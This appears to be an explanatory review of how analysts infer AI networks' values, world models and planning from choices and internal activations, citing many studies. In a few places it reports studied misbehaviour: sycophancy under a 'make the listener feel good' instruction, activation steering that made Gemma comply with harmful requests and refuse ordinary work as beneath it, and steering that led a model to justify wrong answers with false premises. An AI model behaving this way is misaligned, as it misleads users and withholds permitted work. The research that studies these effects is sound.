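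Some ambiguities in the estimates also don't affect predictions about some changes. The three sets of engine costs that fitted the same record differed on the bus's last month, but they all predict 38% after the price rise. The rise adds 1 to the replacement cost in each set, and the bonuses that distinguish the sets still cancel. Their predictions would differ if engines began to wear out faster.

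### Two world models behind the same behaviour

How much can past behaviour show about choices in a new environment if the analyst already knows what the network values? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this question under four main assumptions:

- The network behaves as if guided by a world model, a set of causal relationships among its decision, the information it receives, the outcome it values and other relevant variables.
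- The network takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding, and consider it reasonable for a network trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.
- The analyst can observe the circumstances, decisions and resulting utility, and the network has tried every option often enough to reveal its effects.

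Under these assumptions, the analyst can work out what the network will do in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues use a medical example to show why this prediction may fail in a new environment. A network chooses between treatments A and B, and its only goal is the patient's recovery. The patients are of five equally common types, which neither the network nor the analyst can tell apart. Only types 1 and 4 naturally have blood pressure at a certain level.

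The network then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. The table shows who recovers in the original environment and who would recover with the second drug under two possible world models.

| Patient type | Original: A | Original: B | Model 1, second drug: A | Model 1, second drug: B | Model 2, second drug: A | Model 2, second drug: B |
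|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who recover | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both world models match the original environment exactly, so a network guided by either would prescribe B there. With the second drug, a network guided by Model 1 would still prescribe B, while one guided by Model 2 would switch to A.

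The two models make opposite predictions about patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with the new blood pressure, and the record contains no such patients. Before the change, only patients of types 1 and 4 had that blood pressure. All of them recovered with B and only half recovered with A, so an analyst might expect B to remain the better treatment, but those results don't cover the other types. More records from the original environment would not settle which prediction is correct, and neither would a better estimate of the network's goal, since both models have the same goal.

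### When an analyst can rule out a choice

The analyst can still put limits on the network's preference by considering the worst case for each treatment. The second drug does not change blood pressure in types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. B cures all of them and A cures half, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population. In the worst case for B, the remaining 60% would all recover with A and none would recover with B. B's lead would then be 20 − 60 = −40 points, as Model 2 implies. In the worst case for A, those outcomes would be reversed, and A's lead would be −20 − 60 = −80 points. Since either treatment could be worse than the other, the analyst cannot rule out either choice.

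If 80% of patients already had the new blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, these patients would give B a 40-point lead. The other 20% could not reverse it, so every compatible world model would favour B. In this example, the analyst can rule out A whenever more than two thirds of patients already have the new blood pressure. In general, prediction is easier when the new condition was already common and the choice made a large difference under it.

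Bellot and colleagues prove that the worst-case calculation gives the tightest possible limits without further assumptions. Data from additional environments can narrow them, for instance if the network has also learned the effects of treatment in a trial that fixed blood pressure. But if the network learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, no past behaviour can rule out any choice.

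Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. B's worst case falls from −40 to about −55 points if the network's world model may differ slightly from the original environment. It falls to −64 if the network values a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90% of real recoveries. If the analyst knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, the record again rules out nothing. If the network does not respond reliably to small differences in utility, the analyst can predict its choice only when one treatment's worst-case lead exceeds the smallest difference that reliably affects that choice.

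### Whether networks make the best choice

Language models do not always choose the best available action, even when they are able to find it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested eight models in March and April 2025. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would measure every block several times. Most of the models fell short of what their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

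Newer models may do much better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which language models widely violated the standard axioms of expected utility, but less so when they had more room to reason. A shortfall that varies makes behaviour harder to predict than a constant one does. For example, a model may estimate heights carefully when that is its only task but carelessly as part of a larger one. An allowance for error measured in the first setting would then be too small in the second.

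### What more experiments would add

An analyst who can query a network need not rely on records from one environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover a world model from a system by giving it many different goals. For example, the analyst could have the bus network choose between two goals for ten months that each begin with a fresh engine: wear in at least six of the months, or wear in at most five. Suppose it chooses "at most five", but chooses "at least five" when the alternative is "at most four". If it picks whichever result is more likely, it behaves as if a fresh engine has about a 50% chance of wear in a month.

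Longer goals give more precise estimates. If the true probability is one half, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of it when the system does as well as possible on all goals of up to 51 steps. A system that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one would have to manage goals of 101 steps for the same guarantee. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked well on average even though the systems failed completely at some goals.

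The method normally recovers the real environment, because it assumes that the system is good at achieving goals there. To predict the system's choices, the analyst needs the world model that guides them, which may contain mistakes. Richens and colleagues note that the method recovers this model instead if the system is competent by the model's standards. They also prove that if a system considers only immediate results, the analyst can learn nothing from its choices about the probabilities of what follows an action, however many immediate goals the analyst tries.

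Even complete knowledge of those probabilities may not reveal which variables cause which. In the medical example, the analyst would need to see how the network responds when something changes blood pressure directly. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system's policies across a large enough set of such changes determine an approximate causal model, which becomes exact if the policies are optimal.

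Experiments can therefore resolve much of the uncertainty if they include the right kinds of change. In the medical example, one prompt stating that the patient takes the second drug would show which treatment the network prescribes. That answer can be used to predict its choices in a real clinic only if we assume that it responds to a written description as it would to the clinic's records.

### Forecasting the effect of new instructions

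*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fitted costs could predict the effect of a new prompt. The researchers asked GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout to decide whether a patient had structural heart disease, whether a patient had diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from public patient datasets, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models that clinicians had specified.

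Decisions alone cannot separate a network's probabilities from its penalties for errors and deferrals, so the researchers asked the network for the probability of the condition in one context and for a decision in another. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then used a logit model to estimate the relative penalties for a miss, a false alarm and a deferral.

Suppose the fitted costs are 2 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.65 for a deferral, and the network outputs a 30% probability of heart disease. The expected cost is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for ruling out the disease, 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it and 0.65 for deferring, so the fitted rule predicts that the network will rule it out. If a new prompt sets the cost of a miss at 10, the expected cost of ruling out the disease rises to 3, and the rule predicts a deferral.

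The consistency score is the percentage of decisions that match the lowest-cost option. The table compares scores based on the costs the networks reported with scores based on the costs fitted to their decisions. The researchers fitted the costs separately for each prompt.

| Network | Self-reported costs | Fitted: original prompt | Fitted: network's own probability added | Fitted: reference probability added | Fitted: costs stated in prompt |
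|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The fitted costs described the decisions much better than the self-reports did, but they had the advantage of being fitted to those decisions. A high score can also be uninformative. In some tasks, the networks almost always deferred under the original prompt, and any set of costs with a near-zero cost for deferring would match those decisions.

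The self-reports exaggerated the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm in all four network settings. This may be partly because the question asked what the costs *should* be. A network could give a sensible answer about how to design a diagnostic system and still decide differently itself. Showing the network a particular patient before asking did not reliably reduce the mismatch.

The fitted costs also depend on the reported probabilities. Adding random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio for the original prompt by at most 2.5%. Other research suggests that a network's reported probability captures much of what affects its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that decisions often depended on information that the reported probability left out, but this dependence was slight for the strongest models. *Beliefs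 and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) accurately reconstructed the most capable models' responses to 16 different prompts from a single number representing a belief. However, a network that always acted on double the odds it reported could pass such tests even though its fitted costs would be wrong.

To test the fitted costs, Yamin and colleagues tried two kinds of new prompt. In a cost prompt, they specified how much each error and a deferral should count. In a probability prompt, they gave the network a reference probability calculated from the patient data or the clinicians' model. To predict how much each change would reduce the total cost of the decisions, given the patients' true conditions, they replaced either the fitted costs or the reported probabilities in the decision rule and left the other unchanged. They then compared the predicted reduction with the actual one.

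For cost prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.56, so the fitted rule accounted for only about 31% of the variation in actual gains. The networks' fitted costs usually moved towards the stated costs, but some fell short and others overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) also found that instructions about values can have inconsistent effects. Researchers asked language models to rank 16 values, then put each model's own ranking in its prompt. The choices of a few small models then matched their rankings better, but those of many other models, including every Claude model tested, matched less well.

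For probability prompts, the correlation was −0.26, so a larger predicted gain did not generally mean a larger actual one. The prediction assumed that a better probability would leave the costs unchanged. But the networks deferred less often when the prompt included a probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen. This happened even when the prompt only repeated the probability they had reported themselves. If the networks had already been acting on that probability with fixed costs, repeating it should have changed nothing.

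### Why refitting is a weaker test

Yamin and colleagues then re-estimated the costs from the decisions made after each change. With these new costs, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.91 for cost prompts and from −0.26 to 0.75 for probability prompts.

These higher figures measure fit rather than prediction in the ordinary sense, because the new costs are estimated from the same decisions they are used to explain. If a network always deferred before a change and never deferred afterwards, an analyst could fit a very low cost of deferral to the first set of decisions and a very high one to the second. Together, the two fits would account for the change almost perfectly, but nobody could have predicted it from the first fit alone. A hospital deciding whether to add probabilities to its prompts would have only the costs fitted before the change.

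Refitting can still help explain why a forecast failed. The refitted model's 0.91 suggests that the networks still made something like a trade-off between costs after a cost prompt, and that the original forecasts were off mainly because the networks' decisions did not fully reflect the stated costs. The refitted model could have failed this test, for instance if the decisions had stopped depending on the reported probabilities. The fitted costs changed after probability prompts.

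A stricter test would measure how far each network's fitted costs move towards the stated ones in two medical tasks, then use this to predict its decisions in the other two. It should also compare the sizes of the predicted and actual gains, since predictions that were always double the actual gains would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

### Polite speech under new goals and further training

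In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) refitted a model of polite speech after changes to prompts and to training. In a typical problem, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The prompt gives the speaker's true rating, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

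The behavioural model, which psychologists developed for people, gives each remark a utility:

*U* = *w*₁ × information + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × self-presentation.

Information is higher when the listener can infer the true rating, and kindness is higher when the remark suggests a good one. Self-presentation measures how well the remark conveys that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Another parameter, *φ*, describes the balance the speaker wants to convey, from 0 for seeming entirely kind to 1 for seeming entirely informative. A softmax converts the utilities into choice probabilities.

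The researchers told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Telling them to be informative raised the fitted weight on information, while telling them to make the listener feel good sharply lowered both that weight and *φ*. The shifts were larger than those in people given similar goals, whose *φ* was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind.

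The instruction to make the listener feel good mainly increased the weight on self-presentation, although an analyst might have expected it to increase the weight on kindness. The researchers interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. They refitted the model for every instruction, so the results show that its parameters respond to new goals but do not test whether the original weights could have predicted the response. On held-out choices, the model's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, but these choices came from the same mix of instructions as the ones used for fitting.

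The researchers further trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two datasets of preferred responses with two algorithms, making eight combinations, and refitted the model of polite speech at regular intervals. The estimates shifted most in the first quarter of this training, so those from the start would soon have been out of date. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on information than training on a dataset from Anthropic that emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness.

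Some differences between the two language models lasted. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with both datasets and both algorithms, and less weight on self-presentation. The original weights would therefore have been a poor guide to the final values, but a better guide to which model would put more weight on information.

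## Whether the fitted rule describes the internal computation

A behavioural model can fit a network's choices closely and predict new ones accurately even if the network does not compute what the model describes. Different procedures can produce the same choices, as the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule do for hotel rooms. To conclude from the fit and predictions that the network uses the model's procedure, the analyst must also assume that no other procedure the network could have learned would match its choices equally well.

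### Models of clinicians

Psychologists faced the same problem when they fitted regressions to clinicians' judgements. In 1960, Paul Hoffman argued that such a regression could represent a clinician's judgement without describing the mental process behind it. He called these representations "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

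Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) found that a linear model of a clinician's judgments could be more accurate than the clinician. In data that Paul Meehl had collected, 29 clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the regression's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. The models also tended to do better than the psychologists on new cases.

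The reason is that people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, whereas a regression always gives it the same rating. Goldberg used a formula that separates this effect from the others:

clinician's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

model's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ.

*R*ₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ measures how well one can predict the clinician's ratings. *G* is the correlation between these two weighted sums, and *C* is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the diagnosis and what they leave unexplained in the ratings. On average, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77, *G* was 0.68 and *C* was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the clinician, the first term falls to 0.24 and the second adds about 0.05.

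That extra 0.05 suggests that the psychologists picked up some useful information that a weighted sum could not capture. The models were more accurate even though they left out this part of the psychologists' judgement. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which removed much of the inconsistency. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the model of it correlated 0.33. The individual models' advantage had come from their consistency, so it was not evidence that they described how the psychologists thought.

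Even at temperature zero, a network's choices can change with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options. A regression fitted across many wordings and orders averages out these effects. The regression might therefore make better choices than the network and still describe the network's computation badly.

### As-if and process views

Some economists, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), argue that the process underlying choices is irrelevant to their work. In their view, a utility function summarizes consistent choices and has no implications for the brain. If two theories predict the same choices in every situation, an economist has no reason to distinguish between them, and brain data cannot refute either. By this standard, a planning model that correctly predicts how many engines a network will replace is a good model, whatever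 happens inside the network.

Dennett, whose work inspired the measure of goal-directedness described earlier, argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. By this standard, a utility function that predicts thousands of choices from eight numbers describes a real pattern, even if no part of the network stores the function, just as a chair has a centre of gravity even if no atom is located there.

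Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued the opposite in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010). They objected that economists often respond to odd behaviour by adding parameters to a utility function. The extra parameters improve the fit but can make the theory less realistic, because a person who really maximised the new function would have to calculate even more. Berg and Gigerenzer wanted economists to study the actual steps of a decision, such as what information people look up and when they stop looking. These steps also matter for prediction, because two procedures that produce the same choices in familiar conditions may produce different choices in new ones.

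When the analyst can present the new conditions to the network, a defender of the as-if view can reasonably reply that any such disagreement would show up in choices, so the analyst only needs to record more of them. This does not help a developer who wants to remove or edit part of the network, because the intact network's choices do not show what each part does. The as-if view is enough for many predictions, but a claim that the network computes the fitted rule requires evidence from inside the network.

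### Reading a quantity and changing it

As a neural network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often search these for a quantity such as utility with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations:

estimated utility = *w* · *x* + *b*.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The researchers choose *w* and *b* so that the probe's output matches the fitted utilities of some options, then test the probe on other options.

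An accurate probe does not show that the network uses utility to choose. Suppose the hotel network with coefficients of 2 for the view and −0.05 for each euro represents the view and the price separately, perhaps because it may have to repeat the room's description. A probe can combine the two signals into 2 × view − 0.05 × price and recover the fitted utility exactly. It could recover 7 × view + 0.3 × price equally well, although the network does not use that combination to choose. A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with utility, such as the topic of an option, or information that no later layer uses.

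Researchers can test whether a signal matters by changing it. They can add a multiple of *w* to the activations, which is called steering, or switch the signal off. The behavioural model predicts how much the choices should change. If steering raises the utility of the view room by 1, the log-odds of choosing it should rise by 1 at every price:

| Extra price of the view room | Chosen before steering | Predicted after steering |
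|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 88% | 95% |
| 40 euros | 50% | 73% |
| 80 euros | 12% | 27% |

If steering instead made the network choose the view room 99% of the time at every price, the signal would affect choices, but not in the way the model predicts. Steering in a random direction with the same strength is a useful control, since any large enough disturbance may change a network's answers. Even a successful intervention can mislead if it puts the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

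### Utilities over possible events

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in both the choices and the activations of language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. Their behavioural model gives each event a normal distribution of utilities, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing event *x* over event *y* is

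Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is 84%.

This model fitted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. The largest also rarely chose in circles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. For these models, the chance of such a cycle among three randomly sampled events was below 1%.

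The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations as the model read one event at a time. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models contain internal representations of utility. The probes support only the weaker conclusion that the activations contain enough information to calculate the utilities. Any system that understands the text will represent many differences between an asteroid impact and a gift of $500,000, and a probe could combine those differences into a utility that the system never uses.

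The researchers also tested a method they call utility control, in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answers as a simulated citizens' assembly. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly on held-out questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This does not test the probes, because the training changed the answers by adjusting the network's weights. A test of the probes would have altered the signal they found and left the weights unchanged.

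Another of their findings shows that different mechanisms can produce the same choices. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference. They point out that averaging over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 preference, makes the utilities predict held-out choices better. But a fixed bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice only when the utilities were close. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too.

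Critics have questioned whether these utilities affect anything besides answers to this kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues found some effect in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But in the writing tasks described earlier, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement for preferred outcomes in any of the 28 combinations of network and task. Some promised outcomes did affect the quality of the writing. When success would fund a harmful cause, judges preferred the resulting work to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. However, the fitted utilities did not predict when an outcome would have an effect.

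Yamin and colleagues point out another limit, that *Utility Engineering* estimates a ranking of outcomes, whereas many real decisions are between actions with uncertain outcomes. Those decisions also depend on the sizes of the utilities, and language models' numerical judgements can be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a particular person would pay for various items. If the answers are consistent, a person who would pay $50 for a lamp and $80 for a chair should be indifferent to paying $30 to exchange the lamp for the chair. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they do not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results, but they are a reason to check the sizes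 of fitted utilities as well as the ranking.

### Steering choices between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by changing the signal their probe had found. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as maths problems and writing requests, and had each model choose one to complete. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations.

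On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For topics that the researchers had left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. To check whether the probe was relying only on the content of each task, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate system that represents the meaning of text. The second probe was less accurate.

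Changing the character the model played provided a further check. By default, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones, while the probe on the separate text system still scored them lower. For Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's weights to the activations for one task and subtracting them from the activations for the other. Varying the strength and sign of this change moved the chance that Gemma chose the steered task from about 1% to 99%. Steering in a random direction had no effect. The same method produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though Qwen's utilities were easier to decode. Qwen may not use the signal, but Gilg and colleagues also suggest that steering a single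 layer may work differently in Qwen, which sends each piece of text through only some of its components.

Even in Gemma, the results differ from what a simple utility model predicts. When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its score could stop Gemma from choosing it, but raising it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. If steering just added to or subtracted from utility, the log-odds would move equally far in both directions. The researchers suggest that most harmless tasks already have high utility for Gemma, which leaves little room for an increase. The probe generalised best from layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23, so the layer where a quantity is easiest to read may not be the one where it has the most influence.

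Steering also changed behaviour unrelated to choosing between tasks. Positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65% and led it to turn down some ordinary work as beneath it. The signal therefore has a broader role than the fitted utility, which describes only choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues add that the signal is not unique, since they found other, independent directions in the activations that also track preferences.

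Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with an internal signal instead of a fitted utility. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with various emotions and used its activations to find a direction for each emotion. They then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the activity activated the "blissful" direction. For the "hostile" direction, the correlation was −0.74.

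Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen an activity half the time against some alternative would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, those that correlated more strongly with the scores also had larger steering effects (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers derived the emotion directions from stories rather than selecting them to match the choices. The preference scores alone would not have revealed a link to emotion concepts.

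### A signal shared with factual judgements

An internal signal that looks like utility may also have a more general role. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. In layer 28 of 48, the direction in which the activations varied most accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers.

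Steering along this direction changed more than the model's opinions. It shifted judgements about whether news headlines were positive or negative and made the model favour words such as "correct" over "incorrect", but it did not affect choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". It also changed answers to factual questions. When the researchers steered the model towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, the model sometimes supported that answer with a false premise. In one case, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes before "house".

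Lu and colleagues argue that a single signal represents both what the model considers good and what it accepts as true. An analyst who fitted separate decision models to its value judgements and its factual answers would have no reason to expect a shared cause. The choices could reveal biases in each task, but only an intervention showed that the same signal affected both.

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones in both Gemma and Qwen. Its output may therefore reflect a broader kind of approval or agreement, of which a preference between tasks is one example. The label "utility" correctly describes how the output relates to those choices but could be too narrow for what the network represents.

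### Planning in a puzzle game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no built-in simulator of the game, yet it plays well and solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move. This behaviour suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned rules of thumb could also produce it.

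The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. All did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predictions formed connected routes, often from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute.

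To test whether these routes guided the network, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. The table compares interventions based on trained probes with those based on random probes.

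| Layer | Player's route: trained / random | Box's route: trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

This is strong evidence because the researchers predicted a particular sequence of moves that a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce. It supports the view that the network plans, which its behaviour had already suggested. The activations also gave clues about how it plans, as routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. Bush and colleagues rely more on individual examples for this description of the method and for the claim that the network evaluates its plans.

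The result is evidence that the network plans in a broad sense, but it does not support every planning model that might fit the network's moves. For example, it does not test the smoothed Bellman equation. An analyst could fit that equation to the moves and estimate a discount factor, but the network might not contain anything that corresponds to the discount factor.

### Error signals in learning

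A learning model is a more specific claim about the computation, because it includes a quantity that should change after every result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such a quantity in Meta's Llama 3 70B. In each round of their main task, Llama chose left or right, moved to a new state without receiving a reward, then chose again and received one. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven.

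The researchers compared two learning rules. Both keep running values, like the model that analysts fit to bandit tasks, but one of them, called Q-learning, also takes future rewards into account. Its error signal, known as the temporal difference error, is

error = reward + *γ* × value of the best next action − old value,

where *γ* is the discount factor. Suppose going left has an old value of 0.5, pays nothing and leads to a state where the best action is worth 0.8. With *γ* = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the value of going left rises. The short-sighted rule sets *γ* to zero, which makes the error −0.5 and lowers the value.

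Q-learning described Llama's choices better than the short-sighted rule did, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864 (lower is better). A rule that repeated earlier actions scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

To search the activations, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in block 34 of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. It jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected state. Switching this feature off made Llama perform worse. It also made Llama's choices less like Q-learning, which switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not do.

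The behavioural and internal evidence therefore agree here, but only partly. With a correlation of 0.58, the error accounts for about a third of the variance in the feature. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge the imperfect match and suggest adding a tendency to repeat actions to the behavioural model. A more demanding test would raise the signal after a single choice and check whether Llama becomes more likely to repeat that choice by the amount the learning rule predicts.

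The researchers also found structure in Llama's activations that its predictions alone could not have revealed. They gave it a long sequence of names produced by a random walk through a network of 15 points in three clusters, and asked it to predict the next name. Llama's activations distinguished the points that connected one cluster to another, although it did not need this information for the task. Features in its activations also matched a map of which points tend to follow one another over many steps (a correlation of up to 0.62) better than they matched a simple table of next steps (up to 0.49).

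### Using errors to narrow down mechanisms

Detailed behaviour can sometimes help researchers choose between possible mechanisms before they examine any activations. In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) studied a memory task in which a person or monkey sees several coloured items and then recalls the colour of one of them. Subjects sometimes report the colour of a different item, more often when it was close to the one they were asked to recall.

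The researchers trained artificial networks on three kinds of simulated responses. One had no such mix-ups, another had them equally often at every distance between items, and the third had more of them when the items were close. Only the networks trained on the third kind developed activity resembling recordings from macaque brains. The resemblance held even in trials without a mix-up, so training on realistic errors also affected how the networks handled correct answers.

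The researchers tuned their model by hand to show typical human errors, and its simulated responses resembled the macaque recordings only qualitatively. Other mechanisms might produce the same errors. Still, the comparison gives analysts a reason to check where a fitted rule and a network make mistakes, as well as how often. If a rule matches a network's overall accuracy but makes mistakes in different places, the rule's internal quantities are poor candidates to look for in the network's activations.
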